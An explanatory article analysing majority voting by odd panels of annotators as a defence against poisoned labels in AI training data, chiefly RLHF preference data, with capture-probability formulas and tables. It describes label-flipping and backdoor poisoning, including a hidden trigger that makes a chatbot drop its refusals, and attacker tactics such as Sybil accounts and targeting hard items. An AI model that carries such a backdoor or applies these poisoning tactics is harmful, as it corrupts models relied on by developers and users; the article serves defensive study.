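# Majority Voting by Odd Panels of Annotators as a Defence Against Poisoned Labels

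## Poisoned labels and the panel meant to stop them

Label poisoning is an attack on an AI model through the labels in its training data. Models learn partly from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph tagged with the animal's name, a forum message marked as abusive or harmless, or a pair of chatbot answers with the better one marked. Developers buy these labels in bulk, often from contractors they have never met. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ImageNet, an influential image collection with about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Some workers in a group that large will label badly, and a few may do it on purpose.

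The usual protection is to ask several people the same question and go with the majority. In the version discussed here, an odd number of people work separately, and any item they don't agree on goes back for more votes instead of into training.

An *item* is something that needs a label, and an *annotator* is a person or AI system that labels items. The *pool* is all the annotators who could label an item, and the *panel* is the group that actually labels it. A *malicious annotator* gives wrong labels deliberately, not because they are tired, confused or lazy.

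### How a false label gets in

Much of what makes a chatbot's answer good is hard to write down as a rule, so developers ask people to compare answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, people compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their recorded choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores answers. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

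Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner makes a stronger cleaner. The chatbot generates two answers. Answer A warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and answer B recommends mixing them in equal parts. The question and the two answers form one item, which has two possible labels, "A is better" and "B is better". An annotator from the pool reads both answers and picks A. The software stores the question with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected answer.

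That record then joins many thousands of others. Rando and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that the reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and that training adjusts the model until chosen answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them without any input from annotators.

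A false label enters the data when the annotator clicks on an answer. If the annotator had picked B, the record would have the same three fields with the two answers swapped, and its format would not show that the label was false. Training would raise the score of answers like B. The effect could extend beyond bleach, because a reward model is meant to generalise from the comparisons people made to questions those comparisons didn't cover.

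*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats an annotator who can change only the label, not the question or the answers, as arguably the most realistic attacker. Rando and Tramèr assume an attacker who can also write the question and hide a secret trigger word in it.

Developers now also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a sum with a known result. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this training uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. Lambert therefore describes human feedback as one part of a larger process, used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

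Human review is still a large operation. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of answers. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

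### Careless, random, hostile, organised

Most wrong labels probably come from people who mean no harm. A careless annotator wants to finish the job and mostly tries to get it right, but may skim, misread, or not know enough chemistry to spot an error in an answer. The *honest error rate* is how often an honest annotator labels an item wrongly. Different annotators make these mistakes on different items, which is what matters for a majority vote.

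A random spammer labels items for the pay and makes no effort to get them right. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define spammers exactly for items with two possible labels. An annotator's score is the share of truly abusive messages they mark as abusive plus the share of truly harmless messages they mark as harmless. A perfect annotator scores 2, and a spammer scores 1 because their labels are unrelated to the truth. An annotator who catches 90% of the abusive messages is still a spammer if they also mark 90% of the harmless ones as abusive (0.9 + 0.1 = 1).

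Raykar and Yu call an annotator below 1 malicious because the labels are wrong more often than blind guesses would be. Their definition depends on behaviour, not motive, so a person who has misunderstood the instructions and answers everything backwards counts as malicious, just as a saboteur does.

The best-known recent case of bad labelling in AI work involved spam. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore recounts an Inc. magazine investigation into a programme that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran to train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents that Inc. obtained, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to employ experts, but a former queue manager said that there were no background checks and that nobody verified degrees.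 Many spammers still got paid, and some whom the company caught came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Scale AI disputed the story, saying that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers.

This was carelessness and fraud. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone was trying to change how Google's models behave, so it is not a proven case of poisoning. But if people with no interest in the work could enter the pool, get caught and return, someone planning to poison the labels presumably could have too.

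There is at least one first-hand account of deliberate sabotage. In September 2026, a contractor who had worked on training models for several AI companies told 404 Media that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random, so the same person was a saboteur on some items and a spammer on others. The contractor doubted it mattered: "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". Hundreds of other people were rating too. Cox (2026) reports this in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article mainly about contractors fired for having a chatbot do their work. One anonymous account can't show how common such sabotage is.

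Whether the contractor's doubt is justified depends on what the hundreds of others were rating. If several of them rated the same pairs of answers as the saboteur, and the developer took the majority label, they would usually have outvoted the saboteur. If each person rated different pairs, every false label went into the data, and the other labels only diluted their effect.

A coordinated attacker has more votes than a spammer and a more definite aim, which may be a chatbot that recommends a certain product or one that drops its refusals when a prompt contains a trigger word. The votes can come from several people working together or from one person with several accounts (*Sybil accounts*). Sybil accounts are plausible because there is a black market in annotator accounts, which AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*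 (2023) simulates both spam and collusion. Its spam workers choose labels at random, while its colluding workers all give an item the same label to steer the majority.

Such a group can pursue two goals. *Flipping* means getting the wrong label accepted. *Blocking* means keeping an item disputed so that it never reaches training, which may suit an attacker who wants the model to see fewer warnings about toxic gas. The attacker's strength is the *pool share*, the fraction of votes in the pool that malicious annotators control.

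Majority voting works best against careless annotators. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it implicitly assumes equally reliable annotators whose votes are statistically independent, and scattered honest mistakes come reasonably close to meeting those assumptions. Random spam weakens the majority but doesn't consistently favour the wrong answer. A lone saboteur does favour it, but has only one vote and succeeds only if enough honest annotators make a mistake on the same item. Coordinated attackers violate the independence assumption, and whether the majority withstands them depends on how many are on the same panel.

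### When one person decides the label

Some of the most influential preference data had no panel, so each label was one person's choice. In Anthropic's data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, where workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful reply. Rando and Tramèr, who used this data for their experiments, state that a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the two answers.

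A patient saboteur could also pass Anthropic's checks. The researchers spot-checked workers' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. They banned a small number for very low-quality data but did not filter anyone on agreement with others. When they measured agreement afterwards, their own researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. An occasional false label is very hard to spot amid that much ordinary disagreement.

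The work was also concentrated in a few hands. When Anthropic picked out its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. One hostile person among them could have come close to the 5% or so of mislabelled data that Rando and Tramèr needed to carry a hidden trigger through the whole training process. There is no sign that anyone tried. Anthropic's researchers were betting that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set, and for making a useful assistant they seem to have been right. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompt and another rank the answers.

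OpenAI worked in much the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports a team of about 40 contractors who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons received only one contractor's label because of cost. The paper says that several labels per comparison would have helped find questions on which people disagree, but it doesn't mention attackers at that point.

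More recent research data sets often have several votes per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studies MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. Yet *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref using only one of the four annotations, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] data collection". So at least some researchers still regarded one vote per comparison as normal in late 2025. AI companies' current practice may differ, but they publish little about it.

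### The defence, step by step

Before labelling starts, the developer fixes three numbers. One is the panel size, *n*, which is odd. Another is the *quota*, the number of matching votes a label needs. The smallest quota above half is a *simple majority*, so three votes out of five, but a developer can ask for four or for all five. The third is the *cap*, the largest number of votes an item may receive. Each item then goes through the same procedure:

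1. Draw *n* annotators at random from the pool.
2. Collect one vote from each, without showing anyone the other votes.
3. If a label has reached the quota, accept it and put the item in the training set.
4. If no label has, the item is *disputed*. The *re-queue rule* sends it back to the pool for more votes.
5. If the item reaches the cap and is still disputed, stop, and keep it out of the training set.

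The bleach question might go to a panel of five with a quota of four. Two malicious annotators on the panel vote for B, the answer that recommends the mixture, and the other three vote for A. Neither answer gets four votes, so the item goes back to the pool. If the quota had been a simple majority, the developer would have accepted A immediately. With one annotator per item, the label would have been B if either malicious annotator had been assigned the item.

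The random draw in step 1 matters because, if annotators can choose individual items, a small group of saboteurs can concentrate on the few it cares about. Their low share of the pool then no longer protects those items. Cox reports that contractors in Project Lily could choose their tasks from a dashboard. Votes are kept secret in step 2 because annotators who see earlier votes may copy them, which would give a saboteur who votes first more than one vote's worth of influence.

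Step 4 does not check why a panel split. A 3–2 vote can come from two attackers on a panel of five, or from five honest people choosing between two decent answers. Given agreement rates of 63% and 73%, honest splits will be common in preference data, and each one requires extra votes under a strict quota. Even without re-queuing, a panel of five needs five times as many votes as a single annotator, which is a serious drawback given that OpenAI settled for one because of cost.

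## What an odd majority does to an attacker's chances

The protection that extra votes provide depends on the attacker's share of the pool and on how often honest annotators make mistakes. It can be calculated exactly in the simplest case, where each item has two possible labels, one of them right, panel members vote independently, and the quota is a simple majority.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

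The mathematics comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who asked in 1785 how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions in modern terms. The jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Every juror has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of voting correctly, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. The number of jurors, *n*, is odd.

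Condorcet concluded that a larger jury is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. The encyclopedia calls the second conclusion untenable for real groups, partly because people who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake.

To get the probability of a correct majority, add up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the votes are correct:

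P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

*k* is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* jurors cast them. For three jurors, the sum is 3p² − 2p³. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a jury of three is right 89.6% of the time and a jury of five is right 94.2% of the time.

In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) apply the same formula to annotators. They point out that the benefit of adding annotators depends heavily on how accurate each one is. When each is right 70% of the time, going from one annotator to three raises accuracy noticeably, from 70% to 78.4%. When each is right 90% of the time, going from three to eleven adds little, because a majority of three is already right on 97.2% of items.

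Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof of the first conclusion, and it also shows when the conclusion fails. Take a panel of n = 2m + 1 and add two more votes. They can change the outcome only if the first votes were one apart. If the right label was ahead by one, both new votes must be wrong to overturn it, which has probability (1 − p)². If the right label was behind by one, both must be right to rescue it, which has probability p². Weighting these by how often each situation comes up gives the total change in accuracy:

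C(2m + 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative. When *p* is above 1/2, every extra pair of votes makes the majority more accurate. At exactly 1/2, extra votes have no effect, and below 1/2, every extra pair makes the majority less accurate. Ipeirotis and colleagues call this last case an "adversarial setting", although honest annotators can also produce it if an item misleads most of them.

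*Accord* (2026), a design for settling blockchain disputes with juries, distinguishes a juror's honesty (voting for what they believe) from their competence (believing the right thing), whereas *p* combines the two. An annotator can lack either one, so the attacker's share of the pool and the error rate of honest annotators need separate symbols, *f* and *e*.

Condorcet's formula still works with malicious annotators, but with a lower *p*, if the panel is drawn at random from a large pool. The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right, whereas malicious annotators are never right on an item they attack. Before the draw, however, every seat on the panel has the same chance of going to a malicious annotator, so every vote on an attacked item has the same chance of being wrong. Because the pool is large, the votes are also close to independent, even when the attackers have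 agreed in advance how to vote on that item.

### Why panels are odd

When there are two possible labels, an even panel can tie. If the developer breaks ties with a fair coin, a panel of 2m is exactly as accurate as a panel of 2m − 1, so the last member adds cost but no accuracy. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, state this result for people who put one question to several AI models, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) proves it with a page of algebra.

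Suppose all but one of a panel of 2m annotators have voted. The last vote can matter only if the others have split m to m − 1, and then it either widens the lead or creates a tie.

- The right label leads with probability C(2m − 1, m) · pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹. The last vote is wrong with probability 1 − p, which makes a tie, and the coin then picks the wrong label half the time. The loss in accuracy is ½ · C(2m − 1, m) · pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ.
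- The wrong label leads with probability C(2m − 1, m − 1) · pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ. The last vote is right with probability p, which makes a tie, and the coin then picks the right label half the time. The gain in accuracy is ½ · C(2m − 1, m − 1) · pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ.

C(2m − 1, m) and C(2m − 1, m − 1) are equal, so the gain and the loss cancel.

A panel of four costs a third more than a panel of three and labels no better. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (2017) shows that the formula for four voters with a fair tie-break reduces to 3p² − 2p³, the formula for three. The proof doesn't require *p* to be above 1/2, so the result also holds on attacked items, where the fourth annotator makes the attacker's job neither harder nor easier. The equivalence doesn't apply if the developer sends ties back for more votes.

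### How often attackers capture a panel

Assume for now that honest annotators never make mistakes. The wrong label then wins only if malicious annotators hold a majority of the panel, and the chance of that is Condorcet's formula with *f* in place of *p*:

P(capture) = Σ C(n, k) · fᵏ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Attackers capture a panel of three when they hold at least two of its seats. If they make up 10% of the pool, they get exactly two seats with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the probability of capture is 2.8%. The table gives the capture probability for other cases.

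| Pool share (*f*) | One annotator | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The *leak rate* is the share of attacked items, not of the whole data set, that enter training with the attacker's label. With a simple majority and honest annotators who make no mistakes, it equals the capture probability, which is the chance that the attacker controls most of a panel. If an attacker with 10% of the pool targets 10,000 items, about 1,000 false labels enter training when one annotator decides each item, 280 with panels of three and 86 with panels of five. The leak rate does not measure whether those labels harm the model.

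Panels protect much better against small groups than large ones. When *f* is small, the capture probability is roughly 3f² for a panel of three and 10f³ for a panel of five. Cutting the attacker's share from 10% to 5% makes capture almost four times rarer on a panel of three and more than seven times rarer on a panel of five. However, an attacker with 40% of the pool still captures 29% of panels of seven.

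By the same formula, an attacker who wants to decide one attacked item in ten must control 10% of the pool against single annotators, about 20% against panels of three, 25% against panels of five and 28% against panels of seven. Going from one annotator to three roughly doubles the share the attacker needs, while going from three to seven raises it by less than half. If black-market accounts cost the same however many the attacker buys, a panel of three looks like the best value against this attacker.

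Engineers found the same pattern in volunteer computing, where strangers lend their computers to projects such as SETI@home and a few may return false results. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta analysed a system that accepts a result once *m* copies match. Its error rate is roughly (cf)ᵐ, with *c* between 1.7 and 4. A panel of three, where two matching votes win, has an error rate of about 3f², or (1.73f)², which fits the lower end of that range. Sarmenta concluded that voting works well when *f* is small but is very inefficient when *f* is large. With 20% saboteurs, he estimated that reducing errors to one in a million would take more than 32 times the work of an unprotected system. Labels don't need to be nearly that accurate, but voting becomes inefficient well before errors fall to one in a million.

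Much larger panels make even a large minority of attackers unlikely to win. Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, propose paid juries to check factual claims online and calculate the chance that colluding jurors take over. When 30% of the pool colludes, the colluders take over 7.8% of juries of 11, 2.6% of juries of 21 and 0.94% of juries of 31. The multi-vote preference data sets described above have at most five votes per pair, so panels this large would be a big departure from practice.

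Barbosa and colleagues also prove that, for any pool share below one half, the capture probability is at most exp[−2n(½ − f)²], which shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. The bound is very loose, though, so it is a poor guide to actual risk. For a panel of 21 and a pool share of 10%, it gives 0.12%, while the exact figure is 0.00013%. For a panel of five at the same pool share, it gives 20%, while the exact figure is 0.86%. A developer choosing between three and five annotators should use the exact sum.

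### Small pools

The binomial formula treats every seat as a fresh draw from the same pool. But a panel never includes the same annotator twice, so each malicious annotator who takes a seat leaves fewer for the other seats. In a small pool this makes a real difference, and the right formula is the hypergeometric one. For a pool of *N* annotators, *M* of them malicious:

P(capture) = Σ C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

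The denominator is the number of possible panels, and the numerator is the number with exactly *k* malicious members. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors. If four of them had been malicious, they would have held a majority on 2.2% of panels of three, 0.39% of panels of five and 0.04% of panels of seven. The binomial formula gives 2.8%, 0.86% and 0.27%, so it overstates the risk by a factor of more than two for panels of five and about seven for panels of seven. For a pool of 1,000 with 100 malicious annotators, the two formulas almost agree (0.84% and 0.86% for a panel of five), so the simpler binomial formula is adequate.

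Attackers can't capture a panel if there are too few of them to form a majority. Two malicious annotators in a pool of 20 also make up 10%, but they can never capture a panel of five, which takes three votes. A lone saboteur with one account can't capture even a panel of three, however many items they label. With panels of three, even one of Anthropic's most prolific crowdworkers would have needed another annotator to vote the wrong way on each item they wanted to mislabel.

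Sybil accounts remove this limit, so *M* has to be a count of accounts. Developers who count people instead will overestimate their safety.

### One honest mistake is enough

Honest annotators do make mistakes, and this changes the picture more than any of the refinements above. A vote on an attacked item is wrong if it comes from a malicious annotator, which has probability *f*, or from an honest one who makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − f)e. Call the total *w*:

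w = f + (1 − f)e

If attackers make up 10% of the pool and honest annotators err 20% of the time, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator votes for the wrong label on an attacked item is w = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. By the majority formula, a panel of three then gives the wrong label on 19.1% of attacked items, compared with 10.4% if the pool contains no attackers. A panel of five gives the wrong label on 13.8%, compared with 5.8% without attackers.

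An error rate of 20% is realistic for preference data. Two people who choose between two labels and err independently at rate *e* agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would correspond to an error rate of about 16%, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers to about 25%. These conversions are rough, since some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, in which case there may be no right label.

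The next table shows the share of attacked items that end up with the wrong label when attackers make up 10% of the pool. The figure in brackets is the share with no attackers.

| Honest error rate (*e*) | One annotator | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% (0%) | 2.8% (0%) | 0.9% (0%) |
| 10% | 19.0% (10.0%) | 9.5% (2.8%) | 5.1% (0.9%) |
| 20% | 28.0% (20.0%) | 19.1% (10.4%) | 13.8% (5.8%) |
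| 30% | 37.0% (30.0%) | 30.9% (21.6%) | 26.7% (16.3%) |
| 40% | 46.0% (40.0%) | 44.0% (35.2%) | 42.5% (31.7%) |

Larger panels always have fewer wrong labels here, but they don't always reduce the number the attacker adds. When honest annotators are perfect, moving from one annotator to five cuts the attacker's contribution from 10 percentage points to 0.9. At an honest error rate of 20%, the attacker adds 8 points against one annotator, 8.7 against three and 8 against five, so the panel corrects honest mistakes but hardly reduces the extra damage from the attack. At 30%, the attacker adds 7 points against one annotator and 10.4 against five.

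This happens because attackers rarely need to capture the panel. Consider a panel of three with an error rate of 20%. There are three ways for an attacked item to get the wrong label:

- At least two malicious annotators are on the panel (2.8% of attacked items).
- One malicious annotator is on the panel, and at least one of the two honest members makes a mistake (8.7%).
- No malicious annotator is on the panel, and the honest members get it wrong by themselves (7.6%).

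Panels with exactly one malicious member are three times as common as captured panels, in which malicious members hold the majority. A panel with one malicious member gets the label wrong 36% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a fully honest panel, because a single honest mistake is enough to give the wrong label a majority. The capture probabilities in the first table are therefore a best case for the developer, and are misleading for any task on which honest people often disagree.

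This also means that attackers do best on hard items. Suppose honest annotators err on 5% of votes for easy items and 35% for hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average is still 20%. With panels of five, an attacker who controls 10% of the pool adds 2.3 points to the error rate on easy items and 10.8 points on hard ones, so a sensible attacker would vote honestly on the easy items and save the false votes for the hard ones. Sasahara and colleagues warn against calculating from average accuracy because two sets of questions with the same average can give quite different results under a majority vote.

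The bleach question is probably an easy item because most people can tell which answer is dangerous. An attacker who wants the wrong label there has to control nearly all the votes needed for a majority. A comparison of two long answers about drug interactions would be a better target, because one or two honest annotators may well prefer the wrong answer.

Honest error also lowers the point at which panels backfire. By the formula from Shteingart and colleagues, extra votes start to help the attacker once *w* passes 1/2, which happens when

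f > (½ − e) / (1 − e)

If honest annotators never err, the attacker needs to control more than half the pool. That threshold falls to 37.5% of the pool when honest annotators err 20% of the time, and to about 17% when they err 40% of the time. On items that hard, a developer who responds to an attack by adding annotators could make the majority label less accurate.

Below the threshold, more votes help, but slowly. If attackers hold 10% of the pool and honest annotators never err, keeping wrong labels under 1% of attacked items takes a panel of five. If honest annotators err 20% of the time, it takes a panel of 25, compared with 13 if there were no attackers. Although better instructions or annotators who know the subject would not remove attackers, either may be a cheaper defence than a bigger panel.

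### Is a majority the best way to combine the votes?

Until recently nobody had worked out fully when a simple majority is the best possible use of a set of votes. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, compare it with an ideal rule that knows how often annotators err and how common each label is, and picks whichever label is more probable given the votes. No other rule makes fewer mistakes on average. For two labels and annotators who all have the same error rate on both, the researchers prove that an odd majority matches the ideal rule on every item exactly when

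error rate < share of items with a given label < 1 − error rate

For the majority label to be the best guess, annotators must make mistakes less often than the rarer label occurs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forum messages are abusive, three annotators vote on each, and each errs 30% of the time. About 88 of the abusive messages will get a 2–1 vote for "abusive", but so will about 151 of the harmless ones, so a message with that vote is more likely to be harmless. The ideal rule therefore accepts "abusive" only when all three annotators agree. In the researchers' simulation of this case, the majority vote labelled 78.6% of items correctly and the ideal rule 84.1%.

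The condition doesn't include the size of the panel, because the narrowest possible win on an odd panel is always one vote. It tests whether a one-vote lead is strong enough evidence to outweigh one label being rarer. Panel size does matter when annotators err more often on one label than on the other, and Purificato and colleagues derive a more complicated condition for that case.

Preference data meets the simpler condition. If the software shows the two answers in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" are each right about half the time, so the condition holds for any error rate below 50%. The researchers found the same on a real data set with balanced labels. Its annotators were right only 64% of the time, but with 20 votes per item the majority was right on 94.2% of items and matched their estimate of the ideal rule on every item. On a data set with a 78–22 label split, the majority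 scored 74.0% and the estimated ideal rule scored 78.4%.

The best rule here is the one that makes the fewest mistakes overall, which isn't necessarily the one that is hardest to attack. In the forum example, the ideal rule achieves this while mislabelling most of the abusive messages. Even with no attackers, it labels 66% of them harmless, because one mistaken vote is enough to break unanimity. If attackers who control 10% of the pool try to pass abuse off as harmless, the figure rises to 75%. Under a simple majority, the same attack raises it from 22% to 31%. A developer who worries mainly about sabotage of the rarer label therefore has good reason to keep the majority rule, even where the theorem says it is not optimal.

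The theorem also requires annotators to vote independently, share the same error rates, and be right more than half the time. Malicious annotators violate the last two conditions because they are much less accurate than everyone else and do worse than chance on the items they attack. Purificato and colleagues exclude adversarial workers from their analysis and describe them as an open problem.

How much this matters depends on what the developer knows about individual annotators. *Consensus learning* (Magureanu and Usher, 2024) cites an older result by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush that the best rule weights each vote according to the voter's accuracy. Equal weights are best only if everyone is equally accurate. A developer who could identify the malicious annotators would therefore do better to discount their votes, or even count them in reverse.

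A developer who knows nothing about the individual annotators can't do that. They have to treat the votes on an attacked item as interchangeable, each with the same probability *w* of being wrong. A simple majority is still the best guess from the vote count if the two labels are equally common, attackers target both equally, and *w* is below 1/2 on every item. To do better, the developer needs other information, such as how each annotator voted on other items.

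## When the re-queue rule acts and what the extra votes do

With two possible labels, an odd panel and a simple majority, the re-queue rule never acts as long as everybody votes. Three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and among five votes one label always has at least three, so no item is ever disputed and sent back to the pool. If two malicious annotators land on a panel of three for the bleach question, the answer that recommends the mixture wins 2–1 and enters training. The re-queue rule therefore adds no protection to an ordinary majority vote, though a developer who adopts this set-up may think it does.

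The re-queue rule matters when a panel can end without a winner. This can happen if an item has three or more possible labels, if an annotator doesn't vote, if the quota is higher than a simple majority, or if the winning label must lead by more than one vote.

### Four ways to get a dispute

Suppose a forum message can be harmless, spam or abusive, three annotators vote on it, and two matching votes win. Honest annotators err 20% of the time and pick each of the two wrong labels equally often. By the majority formula, the right label gets at least two votes on 89.6% of items, the same share as with two labels. Each wrong label gets 10% of the votes and wins on 2.8% of items, so the developer accepts a wrong label on 5.6% of items. On the remaining 4.8%, all three annotators choose different labels and the item goes back to the pool. With only two labels, the developer would accept a wrong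 label on those items too, for a total of 10.4%.

If attackers control 10% of the pool and always vote "harmless" on abusive messages, "harmless" wins 9.5% of those messages, "spam" wins 2.3%, and 7.4% are disputed. The attackers do better by all voting for the same wrong label, because each wrong label would win only 5.3% if they split their votes evenly between the two.

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove a general result of this kind for plurality voting, where the label with the most votes wins even if it has less than half. They study language models that answer the same question many times. Merging several wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win, and can make it much less likely to win. In one example, each of 16 votes is right 30% of the time and blank 10% of the time. The right answer wins 7.4% of the time if all the wrong votes go to one answer,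 but 88.7% of the time if they scatter evenly over 32 wrong answers. Coordinated attackers can all choose the same wrong label, whereas honest mistakes often scatter.

The re-queue rule acts only when a panel has no majority, so it doesn't catch panels that the attackers have won. When two malicious annotators sit on a panel of three, "harmless" gets two votes and the developer accepts it immediately. In the forum example, about half of the disputed panels on attacked messages have one malicious member and two honest members who disagreed with that member and with each other. The rest have three honest members who each chose a different label.

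Such splits occur in real data even with five annotators. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators judge whether, given the first sentence, the second is definitely true, definitely false, or neither. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examines 60 items on which at most two of the five annotators agreed. In the published data, these items have a dash instead of a label, and researchers customarily leave them out when they test models.

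Disputes can also arise with two possible labels if one member of a panel of three abstains and the other two disagree. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses two sets of street images whose annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "can't solve". "Can't solve" made up 1.3% of the answers in one set and 4.6% in the other.

The developer has to decide whether a label needs votes from more than half of the whole panel or just more votes than the other label. With two labels, these rules differ only when someone abstains, as Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing* (2021). Suppose honest annotators never make mistakes but abstain 20% of the time, and attackers control 10% of the pool. If a label needs two votes from a panel of three, the wrong label wins on 2.8% of attacked items and 16% are disputed.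 If it only needs more votes than the other label, disputes fall to 8%, but the wrong label wins on 3.8% because a single malicious vote is enough when the other two members abstain.

Another option is to replace the missing vote. In Label Studio, a labelling program, a skipped item can return to the annotator who skipped it or go to somebody else, according to HumanSignal's *Project settings*. Replacement keeps the panel at full size, but it helps attackers on items that honest annotators tend to skip. If half of the honest annotators skip a hard item and malicious ones never do, an attacker with 10% of the pool casts 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 18% of the votes on it. The chance of capturing a panel of three then rises from 2.8% to 8.7%.

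Panels can also grow by accident. Label Studio reserves an item for an annotator for a limited time, and if the reservation expires while the annotator is still working, another person can start on the same item. HumanSignal gives the example of an item meant for two annotators that ends up with three. The same overlap would turn a panel of three into one of four, which can tie. The software has a strict setting to prevent this.

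A higher quota produces many more disputes. If attackers make up 10% of the pool and honest annotators never make mistakes, a first panel of five with a quota of four mislabels 0.05% of attacked items, compared with 0.86% under a simple majority, and 8% are disputed. When honest annotators err 20% of the time, the quota of four cuts wrong labels on attacked items from 13.8% to 2.4%, but 41% of those items are disputed. The developer also has to pay for more votes on the 26% of unattacked items that are disputed.

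The quota can vary from item to item. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis report that the builders of ImageNet used an initial sample of images to decide how many agreeing votes each category needed.

Finally, the developer can require a minimum lead. On a full panel with two labels, this is equivalent to a quota, since four votes out of five is a lead of three. The lead on an odd panel is always an odd number, so requiring a lead of two on a panel of three means requiring unanimity. A required lead differs from a quota only when the developer collects votes one at a time and has no fixed panel size.

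### Extension rules on real platforms

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers labelled ImageNet, had a built-in re-queue rule called SimplePlurality. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes how the rule worked. For each question, the software calculated the percentage of workers who gave the same answer and compared it with a threshold the developer had chosen. It then calculated the share of questions in the task that had an agreed answer. If that share was below a second threshold, the software offered the whole task to another worker, up to a maximum number.

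The second threshold applied to the whole task, so a task could meet it without a majority answer to every question. In Amazon's worked example, three workers answer four questions about a garment. They agree 2–1 on two questions and 3–0 on a third, but describe the fabric as "Furry", "fur" and "furr", which the software treats as three different answers. The task scores 75%. A developer who had set the second threshold at 70% would have received no further votes on the fabric.

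Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* shows how to ask two workers to categorise a product and bring in a third if they disagree. The sample code omits the setting for the second threshold, and according to the policy's description, the software never extends a task without that setting. A developer who copied the code would apparently have got only two votes. The code also sets the agreement threshold at 100%, so a 2–1 result would not have counted as agreement even if a third worker had voted.

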